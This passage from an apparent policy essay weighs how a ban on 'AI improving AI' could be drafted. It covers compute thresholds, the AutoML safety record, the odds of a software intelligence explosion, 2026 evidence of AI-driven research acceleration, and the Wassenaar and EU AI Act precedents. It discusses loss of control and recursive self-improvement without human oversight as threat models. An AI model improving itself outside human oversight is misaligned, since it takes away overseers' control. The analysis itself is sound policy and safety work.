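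Kaplan's figures do not show how much of the progress came from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of data and model design by pairing each year's public model designs with each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. In runs of $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by 3.7. The data gains include those from wider collection and better filtering as well as from better mixture proportions, and the runs were tiny by a frontier lab's standards. Still, a law that closely regulated new architectures and optimizers but exempted data recipes would have missed the larger source of progress in this experiment.

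### Limiting the total computation of a search

One way to close the loophole is to exempt a search only if all its trials together stay below a limit. The difficulty is that effective recipe searches can use less computation than harmless ones. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight per token, which gives these rough totals:

| Work | Models trained | Total computation |
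|---|---|---|
| RegMix search | 512 with 1 million weights | $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP |
| DoReMi search | 2 with 280 million weights | $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP |
| Cat-and-dog search, at two hours a run on an H100 | 50 classifiers | $3.6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP |
| RegMix's test of its predictions | 64 with 1 billion weights | $9.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP |

The RegMix figure is too low because it leaves out the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back, which are a large part of a very small model. Even ten times the figure would be less than a tenth of the total for the cat-and-dog photo search. Any limit strict enough to cover RegMix would therefore also cover the photo search and a great deal of student work.

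A limit on all the computation a company uses for research is harder to avoid. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the total computation that AI companies use to improve capabilities. They prefer overcounting to undercounting, and they treat activities that need little computation as negligible. That spares small laboratories, but the assumption fits recipe searches poorly. DoReMi's search used 8% as much computation as the main run and cut the computation the main run needed by more than half.

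Restricting research computation could still slow the work around the search, such as testing the finalists. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, favors such restrictions and uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{research labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

Halving the computation would reduce the rate to $0.5^{0.45} \approx 73\%$ of what it was. A lab could offset this with 76% more research labor, which AI agents might well supply. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate their computing power. Such figures would help enforce a cap, although a search the size of RegMix would be far too small to be visible in them.

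### Judging a recipe by its effect

A law could instead exempt recipes that bring only small improvements. Regulators would then need a way to measure improvement, and pretraining loss, an obvious candidate, can rank models in the wrong order. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 and its o3 scored 149, as 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's article. GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining loss, but o3 gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning afterwards, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

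Kaplan also warns that developers could make the loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. Changing the data mixture could have the same effect without any intent to deceive. If a lab replaces some web text with mathematics, the model may predict web pages slightly worse but solve more equations. Companies also measure loss on different text, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes, so a regulator could not simply compare their figures.

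Benchmark scores for the finished model would be a better measure, but they are available only after training and can take a lot of computation to obtain. Liu and colleagues estimate that their whole search took nearly 2% of the computation needed to train one model with a billion weights. Testing the predictions on 64 such models therefore took more than 3,000 times as much computation as the search. A frontier lab can afford to prove that a recipe has little effect at a large scale, but a university group usually can't. A rule that put the burden of proof on the researcher would therefore favor the companies that most concern the rule's supporters.

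### Exempting searches by model size

An exemption for searches on small models would be easy to administer and would spare most academic work. It would also exempt the RegMix search, whose models had only a million weights, even if a lab used the result to train a frontier model. The relevant size is that of the model eventually trained with the recipe, but researchers often don't know what that will be. For instance, anyone can use the published DeMix shares. Making researchers responsible for every later use would discourage open research on data, but ignoring later use would let a lab avoid the ban by using or commissioning outside work.

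It seems more workable to require whoever trains the large model to report the recipe and how it was found, even if someone else ran the search. A university could then train 512 tiny models without asking permission, while a lab could not avoid scrutiny by keeping its experiments small. Regulators would have a chance to examine the recipe before a large run begins, though the rule would not stop the search itself.

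The threshold's weakness is that it has to fall over time, because better recipes reduce the size of run that a capable model needs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has recommended $10^{25}$ FLOP for large developers since June 2026. In the same article, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the change may affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would take a thousand H100s about 117 days at full speed, which is beyond nearly all academic groups. But if the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a tenfold reduction in the threshold offsets only about two years of progress.

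## What decades of uneventful use show

Engineers have left tuners running overnight for decades and returned to nothing worse than a crashed job. That history offers a way to defend AutoML without judging search spaces, objectives or compute thresholds case by case. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. AutoML is AI improving AI.
2. People have run AutoML on a large scale for decades.
3. No loss of control followed.
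4. Therefore, AI improving AI is routinely safe.

Published versions of this argument tend to contain only part of it. *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, states the first premise outright: "Recursive self-improvement is already here." Its examples include architecture search and AlphaGo's practice games against itself, both dated 2016. But the post does not conclude that all is well, and it predicts that people will play a smaller and smaller part in AI development, a change it says could feel sudden.

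One commenter comes closer to the conclusion, arguing that self-improvement without a sudden takeoff is evidence against theories that predict one. Another replies that nobody who believes in a sudden takeoff expected such small productivity gains to cause it. Narayanan's remark that AutoML has existed for a long time supports the second premise, though he made it to play down company announcements, not to reassure anyone about future systems.

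The argument is weak because the meaning of "AI improving AI" shifts. The first premise is true if the phrase means one program adjusting another, but in the conclusion it covers everything from a learning-rate search to a language model that designs its successor.

### The record and its gaps

The second premise is solid. In *A Decade of AutoML*, a talk marking an award for the early AutoML system Auto-WEKA, Hutter (2023) points to many projects from the 1990s that evolved neural networks. According to *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (Song et al., 2024), Google's Vizier service had tuned more than 70 million objectives by 2024, and had optimized some of Google's largest products. Not all of that was AI improving AI, since Vizier can tune anything that can be scored, including cookie recipes. But the figure covers only one service at one company, and a single objective can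 take hundreds of trials.

Ordinary harms did occur, and the best known is probably wasted computing. Zoph and Le's architecture search used more than 20,000 times as many GPU-hours as the ENAS search that beat it two years later. Another harm is irreproducible research, which Li and Talwalkar found in architecture search.

Tuning can also make a model less fair while improving its score. Suppose 95% of the validation photographs show animals by day and 5% by night. One classifier labels 96% of the day photographs and 70% of the night ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of 94.70%. A second labels 95% and 88% correctly, for 94.65%. The tuner picks the first because its overall accuracy is 0.05 percentage points higher, even though it mislabels 30% of the night photographs. If the photographs showed people, and the 5% were a minority group, the tuner would pick a biased model for the same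 reason.

None of this is loss of control, and supporters of a ban base their argument on what later systems might do, not on any tuner that escaped its operators. Public databases of AI incidents can't add much because they mostly collect harm from deployed products, often from news stories, and a story about a biased hiring tool rarely explains how the developer chose the learning rate. Finding no tuners in such a database would therefore be weak evidence that tuners had done no harm.

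Outsiders see even less of what happens inside the leading labs. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that policymakers lack reliable visibility into automated AI research and depend too much on what companies choose to disclose, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. If no incidents are reported involving a lab's internal research agents, it could be because the lab didn't disclose them. This is hardly a concern for the photo tuner, which thousands of people run in the open.

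### What no incidents in 10,000 runs can prove

Suppose every run has the same probability $p$ of causing an incident, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no incidents in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that an unblemished record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

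If 10,000 runs pass without incident, the incident rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If Vizier's 70 million objectives all passed without incident, the same formula puts the rate below about 1 in 23 million.

The formula assumes that runs are independent and that every incident is noticed. Runs of the same software in the same data centers are not independent. If the danger depends on the kind of search, and the 10,000 runs cover only 20 kinds, the sample is effectively 20 and the bound rises to 14%. If people would notice only one incident in a hundred, 10,000 runs with no reported incident put the rate below only 3%, rather than 0.03%.

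A more basic problem arises when a new system has a feature that the old ones lacked. Imagine that an incident can happen only if the searching program can start jobs and edit files on its own, and that such a program causes one with probability $q$. Random search over learning rates can do neither. The chance of 10,000 uneventful random searches is then

$$P(\text{no incidents} \mid q) = 1 \quad \text{for every value of } q$$

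The record would look the same whether $q$ were one in a billion or one in two, so even 70 million runs are no evidence about $q$. Estimating $q$ requires a new count, using programs that have the feature. Fifty uneventful runs of a self-editing agent would rule out only rates above about 5.8%.

The same reasoning applies to the argument about takeoff in the comments. Suppose someone finds sudden and gradual takeoff equally likely, and thinks the chance that nothing dramatic would have happened by now was 95% if takeoff is sudden and 99.9% if it is gradual. The uneventful years then favor gradual takeoff by a factor of $0.999/0.95 \approx 1.05$, which raises its probability from 50% to just over 51%. The commenter who called such years "relative evidence against the hard takeoff models" was right about the direction of the evidence. Its strength depends on how soon supporters of the sudden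 theory expected trouble, and they say they did not expect it from tools this weak.

A defender of AutoML can accept all this and argue that tuners have been safe because they can't start jobs or edit files, so the law should exempt programs with the same limits. This is a better argument than the original, but it relies on understanding why nothing happened, and the long record mainly helps confirm that explanation.

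### Why a better tuner does not lead to a better tuner

One explanation is that the gains did not compound. Hutter reports that tuning 26 settings made a solver used to verify software 500 times as fast, and tuning 61 settings made CPLEX, a commercial optimization program, 50 times as fast. Two more rounds with the same gain would have made CPLEX 125,000 times as fast as it was originally, but a second search over the same 61 settings starts close to the best combination and can add little. The faster CPLEX does shorten each trial, so the tuner can run more of them, but extra trials help little when few improvements remain.

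A more accurate cat-and-dog classifier does even less for the tuner, because it plays no part in the next search.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, offers a condition for when gains would feed on themselves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) asks how many times AI software doubles in capability each time the total research effort behind it doubles. Call that number $R$. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, twice as capable software means twice as much research labor, and each doubling takes

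$$2^{\,1/R \,-\, 1}$$

times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if $R$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below.

Forethought illustrates this with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, which makes room for a second AI researcher. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the later doublings instead take three papers and then four and a half, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. If that pattern continued, the number would become infinite after eight months, although physical limits would intervene first.

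Forethought gathers estimates of $R$ for past research: 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 3.5 for logic solvers and 1.1 for linear programming, a technique that programs like CPLEX rely on. So $R$ was probably above 1 in the same areas where Hutter's tuners did so well. No explosion followed because people were doing the research. A faster logic solver does not design the next one, and $R$ starts to matter only when the thing being improved also does the improving. Decades without an explosion therefore provide almost no evidence about $R$.

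AutoML's gains did feed back into further research, though indirectly. Drexler's *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* puts AutoML at the routine end of a spectrum of research automation, with programs that write new GPU kernels towards the other end, and argues that such tools together make further progress faster. Over the decades of use, this feedback has passed through people, which slows it, because they have to notice the better tool, learn it and think of something new to do with it.

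A language model that writes research code can shorten it, because the model itself supplies research labor. A better model can write better experiments, which can lead to a still better model. Labor would also be plentiful, since Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a frontier model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Forethought's best guess for $R$ is between 1 and 4 on past trends, but between 0.5 and 2 if the supply of chips stays fixed, since experiments need chips as well as ideas. Long training runs could delay the process further. The lower range includes values on both sides of 1, so it leaves open whether progress would speed up or slow down.

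### Signs of compounding in 2026

The evidence from the labs is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report for a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and said that people remained involved even where AI had taken over parts of the work. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in how quickly the company released them, as Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. He also said that people would continue to oversee the process.

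The two statements may be compatible. Faisal describes AI that helps researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models. The first two are AutoML's traditional jobs, so some of this self-improvement may be ordinary AutoML. AI could also contribute a great deal without raising the overall pace. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, suggests that labs may need better AI just to maintain the pace as progress gets harder.

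OpenAI's figures look more dramatic. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents the company's record of pretraining loss, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes it for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Across 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

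The factor of seven is large partly because the earlier pace was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models improved enormously through later training. The test text was also a small sample. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) thinks the null hypothesis should be that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. That would produce the same bend in the curve with no help from AI. The bend may also mean less than it seems to, because broader indexes of capability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation for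 this mismatch, that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their finding that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. When they included models from all developers, growth was 1.4 times the earlier rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning.

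Anthropic's speed-up could have come from training models to reason by reinforcement learning, rather than from AI agents. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running comment thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced such models in 2024, a year earlier. Nobody credited AI agents then, because the agents were not good enough.

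Even if AI did cause the speed-up, doubling the pace once is different from compounding, in which the pace keeps rising. A good tool can produce a one-time gain, as tuning did when it made CPLEX 50 times as fast. On nostalgebraist's reading, progress at each lab was roughly steady before and after its jump. The analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham can't settle whether OpenAI's progress is compounding, because it fits two straight lines to the data, which assumes a constant pace along each line. A few more years of data would help, but a regulator might not want to wait that long.

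Forecasts differ widely. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Naam, writing before METR's assessment came out, saw no signs of acceleration and estimated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position somewhere in between and breaks the loop into three stages. More capable AI has to supply more research labor, that labor has to raise total research effort even though computing power is limited, and the effort has to produce more capable AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the labor stage and slightly strengthen the case for the rest, but that it "could go either way". A tuner for photo classifiers fails at the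 labor stage, because a better classifier supplies no research labor. That explains why its use has been uneventful, and why its record can't be extended to systems that pass that stage.

### Who can rely on the record

The record supports exempting random search, Bayesian optimization and architecture search over a fixed list, at least from a rule meant to prevent loss of control. People have used these older methods for years at a scale that would have exposed any common danger, and there is a good explanation for why they were safe. An engineer tuning a photo classifier should not have to prove again that the methods are safe.

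The record of uneventful use supports much less in a debate about efficiency. Scher and colleagues want to stop better algorithms from weakening a cap on computation, and a successful search like DoReMi's can weaken the cap without causing any incident. Seventy million uneventful searches therefore don't address their concern.

AI systems that do research have to be judged on evidence about those systems, and so far there is little of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR based this view on an examination of the models and the company's internal data, not on the long history of safe tuning. Kaplan writes that, given the uncertainties about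 alignment, developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

The difficult cases combine old and new parts. If a lab let its newest language model decide what Vizier should search for, and then used the results to train that model's successor, the search software would still have a record of 70 million objectives, but the language model would have a record of a few months.

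## Wassenaar controls on intrusion software as a precedent

A law that exempted the photo tuner but covered AI systems that do research would have to define the difference, and governments have rarely tried to define software by what it does. The closest precedent is probably the 2013 agreement among the 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to control tools for breaking into computers, which they defined by technical function. Security researchers objected that the definition also covered much of their ordinary defensive work, and the United States did not bring a version into force until 2022.

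### What the governments wanted to control

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on conventional weapons and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its members include the United States, Russia and nearly all European Union countries. They agree on the control lists by consensus, and each government applies them through its own laws. A company needs a license to export a listed item, but listing does not ban the item.

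*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the 2013 controls to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. Campaigners pressed the British government to restrict sales of programs that could intercept email, messages and webcam images. Britain and France then negotiated the addition of "intrusion software" to the dual-use list.

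The definition has two parts, and a program must meet both. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) gives the text, which in outline is:

- The program is specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as sandboxing, which limits what a program can reach.
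- It extracts data, changes data, or alters a program's "standard execution path" so that the program follows instructions from outside.

Debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy protection, software for tracking a company's equipment, and hypervisors (which run virtual computers) are excluded.

Wassenaar members controlled systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. A British official explained why in a Wassenaar Arrangement presentation, *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017). Every piece of intrusion software is different, and controlling it could have made any infected device an export violation. For example, a dissident who flew abroad with spyware on a phone would have been exporting a controlled item.

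### How the wording reached defensive work

In October 2014, four computer-security researchers set out the main technical objections in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions … Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014). Their first example is Detours, a Microsoft library that rewrites other programs' code while they run. Developers use it to fix security holes and monitor programs, and malware writers use it to insert malicious code. BlackICE, an early personal firewall, protected Windows computers by changing the execution path of Windows itself.

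Fuzzers, which test programs with large numbers of odd inputs, raise a harder problem. Early fuzzers reported only that a program had crashed, so experts had to work out by hand which crashes an attacker could use, and there were too many to investigate. Newer tools automatically write a working attack, known as an exploit, which proves that the flaw is serious and should be fixed first. This makes them tools for generating intrusion software, even when defenders use them.

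The exclusions gave little protection because they named whole products. A debugger, for example, contains a component that interrupts another program and diverts it to new instructions. If a developer released that component separately, a judge might reasonably decide that it was no longer a debugger.

Bratus and colleagues argue that controlling the tools instead of the intrusion software made matters worse, because no clear boundary separates a program from the tools that make it. Programmers routinely move work out of individual programs into libraries and compilers, which then generate code automatically. Under the 2013 text, a task that was uncontrolled when done by hand could become controlled once someone automated it. Bratus and colleagues consider automation the main way software engineering advances, and they expected the controls to hurt individual researchers and small companies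 most.

Access Now, a digital-rights group, compared the controls with technical documentation of real surveillance products and found them "narrowly-tailored" to products whose only purpose was surveillance. The words "specially designed" give this view some support, since Microsoft did not design Detours to evade antivirus software. But those words make the test depend partly on the developer's purpose, which a function-based definition is supposed to avoid. *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (Bratus, 2015) argues that it does not work to judge software by its technical capabilities without considering intent.

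Under the official examples, two programs with the same function could differ in legal status. The 2017 presentation lists penetration-testing software, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses, as controlled, alongside commercial malware kits for police. It lists open-source penetration-testing software as uncontrolled, because the controls do not apply to anything freely published.

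The controls affected behavior before the United States had adopted them. The law and policy site Just Security reported that VUPEN, a company that sold exploits, had announced it would supply only approved government agencies in approved countries, which was roughly what the controls were meant to achieve. The security blog RCE Security described a less welcome effect, in which a student felt unable to publish a dissertation in full because the controls' wording was unclear.

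### The American proposal of 2015

On May 20, 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the US Commerce Department, proposed a rule to apply the 2013 text. The rule would have required a license for exports to every country except Canada. The Bureau said the controls covered penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. It would normally have refused licenses for tools that supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker.

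American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. A researcher might therefore have needed a license to show an exploit to a foreign colleague in the same office. The Bureau estimated that an application took 58 minutes to complete, not counting the wait for a decision. The wait matters more when a company needs to learn about a flaw before attackers do.

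The Bureau received almost 300 comments. Its later account in the Federal Register (2021) groups them into three complaints: that the entries were too broad and described their targets inaccurately, that the licensing burden fell on legitimate security work, and that the control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple research. The critics included large security companies such as Symantec and FireEye, independent researchers, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group.

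The Bureau published 32 answers to frequently asked questions to clarify the rule, but these drew further objections from industry, according to the law firm Covington (2018). The Commerce Department then withdrew the proposal. In March 2016 the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, promised in a letter to seek removal of the intrusion-software controls from the Wassenaar list. The other members did not agree, and Hinck reports that American negotiators also failed to win narrower language in December 2016.

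### Exemptions in 2017 and an American rule in 2021

The members agreed on substantial repairs in December 2017. They exempted technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", so a researcher could send details of a flaw to whoever was responsible for fixing it. They also exempted software that only provides basic updates. A further change replaced "operation" of and "communication with" intrusion software by "command and control", a phrase that fits an attacker's console better than a defender's monitoring tool. (The American rule dates this change to December 2017 too, but the presentation from that July already contains the new phrase.)

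These changes left the definition of intrusion software as broad as before. The two main exemptions covered technology but not finished software, so they did not automatically apply to a commercial fuzzer that a defender bought. Hinck doubted that the exemptions dealt with legitimate tools used for purposes other than disclosure or incident response.

The United States published its own rule on October 21, 2021, and solved more of the problem with a license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The exception lets companies send controlled items to most countries without applying for a license, but it restricts some destinations and some users, especially foreign governments. It does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with a computer system without the owner's permission.

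Suppose a company sells the same penetration-testing program to a bank that wants to test its own network and to a customer who plans to break into someone else's. Only the sale to the bank could qualify for the exception. The American rule first defined the controlled software by its function, then separated acceptable exports from dangerous ones by who would use the software and for what. This precision makes the exception complicated, and the law firm DLA Piper, in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), calls it "highly fact-specific" and expects it to help with only a narrow subset of exports.

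The rule took effect on March 7, 2022, after a delay, and the Bureau adjusted the exception that May. No major rewrite of the international entries seems to have followed. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, Russia has used its veto to block updates to the Wassenaar list since invading Ukraine in 2022, and several European countries have adopted their own lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated the lists that year, so Russia has evidently not blocked every update.

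### Whether the repaired controls worked

The revisions had to free defensive work from unnecessary licensing while still keeping surveillance tools away from abusive governments. There is some evidence that they achieved the first goal, since CyberScoop reported that policymakers, companies and researchers broadly welcomed the 2017 changes. A count of the licenses that researchers no longer needed would be stronger evidence.

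The record on surveillance is worse. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) reports that between 2018 and 2023 Bulgaria approved exports of surveillance equipment to countries likely to use it for repression. One destination was Azerbaijan, whose authorities have used surveillance technology against journalists and civil society. The definition brought these exports before a licensing office, which approved them, so better wording would not have helped.

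Nobody outside government can say how typical this is. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that the European Commission's public reports contain too little detail to judge whether the European rules work. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and security, still considers export controls the most effective policy response in use, though it says gaps and inconsistencies limit them. One gap is that governments disagree about when surveillance software needs a license if customers use it on a remote server without downloading it, according to SIPRI findings reported in the trade journal WorldECR (2025).

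Governments have since added voluntary measures. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reports that the United States joined Britain and France in November 2026 in backing industry guidelines for commercial spyware, and that human-rights groups said the guidelines fell short.

Supporters of a ban on AI improving AI can read this history as encouraging. They can argue that public consultation exposed a bad text and technical experts helped to repair it, while governments kept their aim of controlling surveillance tools. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who advised the American negotiators, called the progress of 2017 "substantial and important" in an opinion piece for The Hill. She also notes that every other member had already adopted the 2013 controls. Security research continued in those countries, so the original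 wording probably did less harm than its critics had feared, at least where regulators read it narrowly.

That is a fair reading, but the correction took almost seven years, from the American proposal until a rule took effect. Legislators who plan to correct a definition after passing it may not have that long. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues assume, after such a delay a developer could match a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP using less than twice the computation of the fifty-run photo search.

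### The comparison with AI improving AI

"Changing a program's execution path" describes both an attack and a security patch, just as "AI improving AI" describes both a system that designs its successor and an overnight search for a learning rate. Both phrases describe techniques that engineers use every day, and neither identifies what makes some uses dangerous.

The debugger example applies to AutoML as well. An exemption for hyperparameter tuners as products might not cover a tuner that an AI agent calls as one component of a research project, or it might cover the whole project because the project contains a tuner. Regulating the tools that produce a dangerous thing is no easier. Chen and colleagues had a language model write tuning programs in advance, and the boundary between the tuner and the system that made it was as unclear as the boundary between an exploit and a fuzzer.

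Mistakes in wording do more harm in a ban than in an export licensing rule. An exporter caught by an overbroad licensing rule has to fill in a form and wait, but can still use the tool in their own country, while an engineer caught by an overbroad ban has to stop, because there is no licensing officer to let harmless cases through. Khanna's proposal is closer to the export model, because a new agency could approve activity that the law otherwise prohibits, though the Bulgarian licenses show the weakness of that arrangement.

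The Wassenaar controls exempt freely published software, which protects open research and gives researchers a simple way to stay within the law. MIRI's draft treaty would instead forbid publishing banned research, because anyone who reads about a way to train models more cheaply can use it. A ban on AI improving AI would lose much of its purpose if it copied the Wassenaar exemption.

An AI law can more easily limit how many people it affects. Security research depends on many independent researchers and small companies, who find flaws in other people's products and often have to report them across borders. Frontier AI development takes place in a few laboratories, so a law can spare nearly everyone else by naming those laboratories or setting a size threshold, as Becker's bill does with its five labs. A research restriction like Article VIII of the MIRI draft has no such limit and would face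 the Wassenaar problem in full. The small number of laboratories might also make consultation less useful. The 2015 comments came from human-rights and internet-freedom groups as well as industry, but the people who best understand automated AI research mostly work for the companies a ban would restrain.

The greatest difference between intrusion software and self-improving AI is how they cause harm. Intrusion software is dangerous when someone uses it against a victim, so the American rule can depend on who the customer is and whether the computer's owner has agreed. A laboratory that improves its own model always has the owner's permission. Its staff may have excellent intentions and still lose control of the result, which is the accident that supporters of a ban fear. The test of use and permission that allows penetration testing would therefore exempt every frontier laboratory.

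Bratus and colleagues had proposed a different fix, dropping intrusion from the definition and controlling exfiltration, which means secretly sending data off a computer. They reasoned that surveillance cannot happen unless the data reaches the person spying, whatever technique was used to break in. Their version also depends on permission, so it would not transfer directly to AI. But their method of identifying the step that the harm requires could transfer, if supporters of a ban agreed on that step. For Scher and colleagues it would be a gain in efficiency that weakens a limit on computation, and for ControlAI it would be an AI taking over a major part of the work of building the next one.

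## Listing exempt techniques or defining the forbidden function

The Wassenaar negotiators defined software by its function and then spent years adding exemptions, but a legislator could draft a rule on AI improving AI in other ways. Each of these sample rules would fit in a statute:

- Exempt list: no one may use an AI system to improve an AI system, except by hyperparameter search, Bayesian optimization or neural architecture search.
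- Narrow function: no AI system may design or train its own successor without human approval.
- Agency schedule: no one may use an AI system to improve an AI system, except by a method on a schedule that an agency may amend.

None of these comes from a current bill, but older laws resemble them closely enough to give some evidence of how each would age.

### Europe's list of techniques

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to define AI partly by naming techniques. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a working paper with comments from Hungary, Ireland and France, reproduces the wording. The proposal defined an AI system as software that used at least one technique listed in an annex and could produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by people. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and a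 last group of statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimization methods.

This list named what the law covered, so an overly broad entry could make the law cover too much, whereas an overly broad exemption would make it cover too little. Its last group covers every tuner, even random search. Under that definition, the photo tuner would count as an AI and lose its best defense against ControlAI's rule.

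Some people liked the law's breadth. Minimize Regret's *AI Regulation* (2021), a data scientist's blog post, argued that leaving out optimization would have let companies that sold their optimizers as "AI" escape the law by pointing out that their products used optimization.

Others thought the list covered far too much. AlgorithmWatch's *European Council and Commission in agreement to narrow the scope* points out that even a spreadsheet with a statistical formula could have counted as AI. Within months, Commission staff were telling public bodies that "AI" meant only systems whose rules were not set by people. On that reading, an Austrian program that scored job seekers was AI, because its weights came from a statistical regression. The French welfare agency's software could wrongly put claimants in debt, but it was not AI, because people had written its millions of lines of code. ControlAI's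 term "found system" has the same weakness, since it also classifies a program by how it was made rather than by what it can do.

To exclude traditional software, the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (November 2021) added a condition that the system had to work out how to reach its objectives by "learning, reasoning or modelling". The text also required the Commission to check every 24 months whether the list needed changes. At Scher and colleagues' rate of progress, the computation needed for a given capability would fall ninefold between checks.

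Governments also disagreed about who should update the definition. The original proposal let the Commission add similar techniques by itself. A July 2022 draft removed that power but still let the Commission specify and update the techniques within the remaining categories, according to Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission’s powers*.

### The function that replaced the list

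The final AI Act, in force since August 2024, has no list of techniques. It defines an AI system mainly by its ability to infer, from its input, how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which came out in February 2025 and again in a July version, then describe four kinds of system that fall outside the definition or may do so:

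- systems that improve mathematical optimization, or that speed up or approximate well-established optimization methods;
- basic data processing, such as filtering a database or using a spreadsheet without AI features;
- classical heuristics, meaning fixed rules and trial and error, as in a chess program that looks ahead with a hand-written scoring rule;
- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

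The entry on optimization fits much of AutoML. Its examples include a machine-learning model that approximates functions in an optimization problem, as the Gaussian process in a tuner does, and software that speeds up optimization with "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies". A learned optimizer also fits the second description, so the entry might exempt both the photo tuner and the ten optimizers that trained one another.

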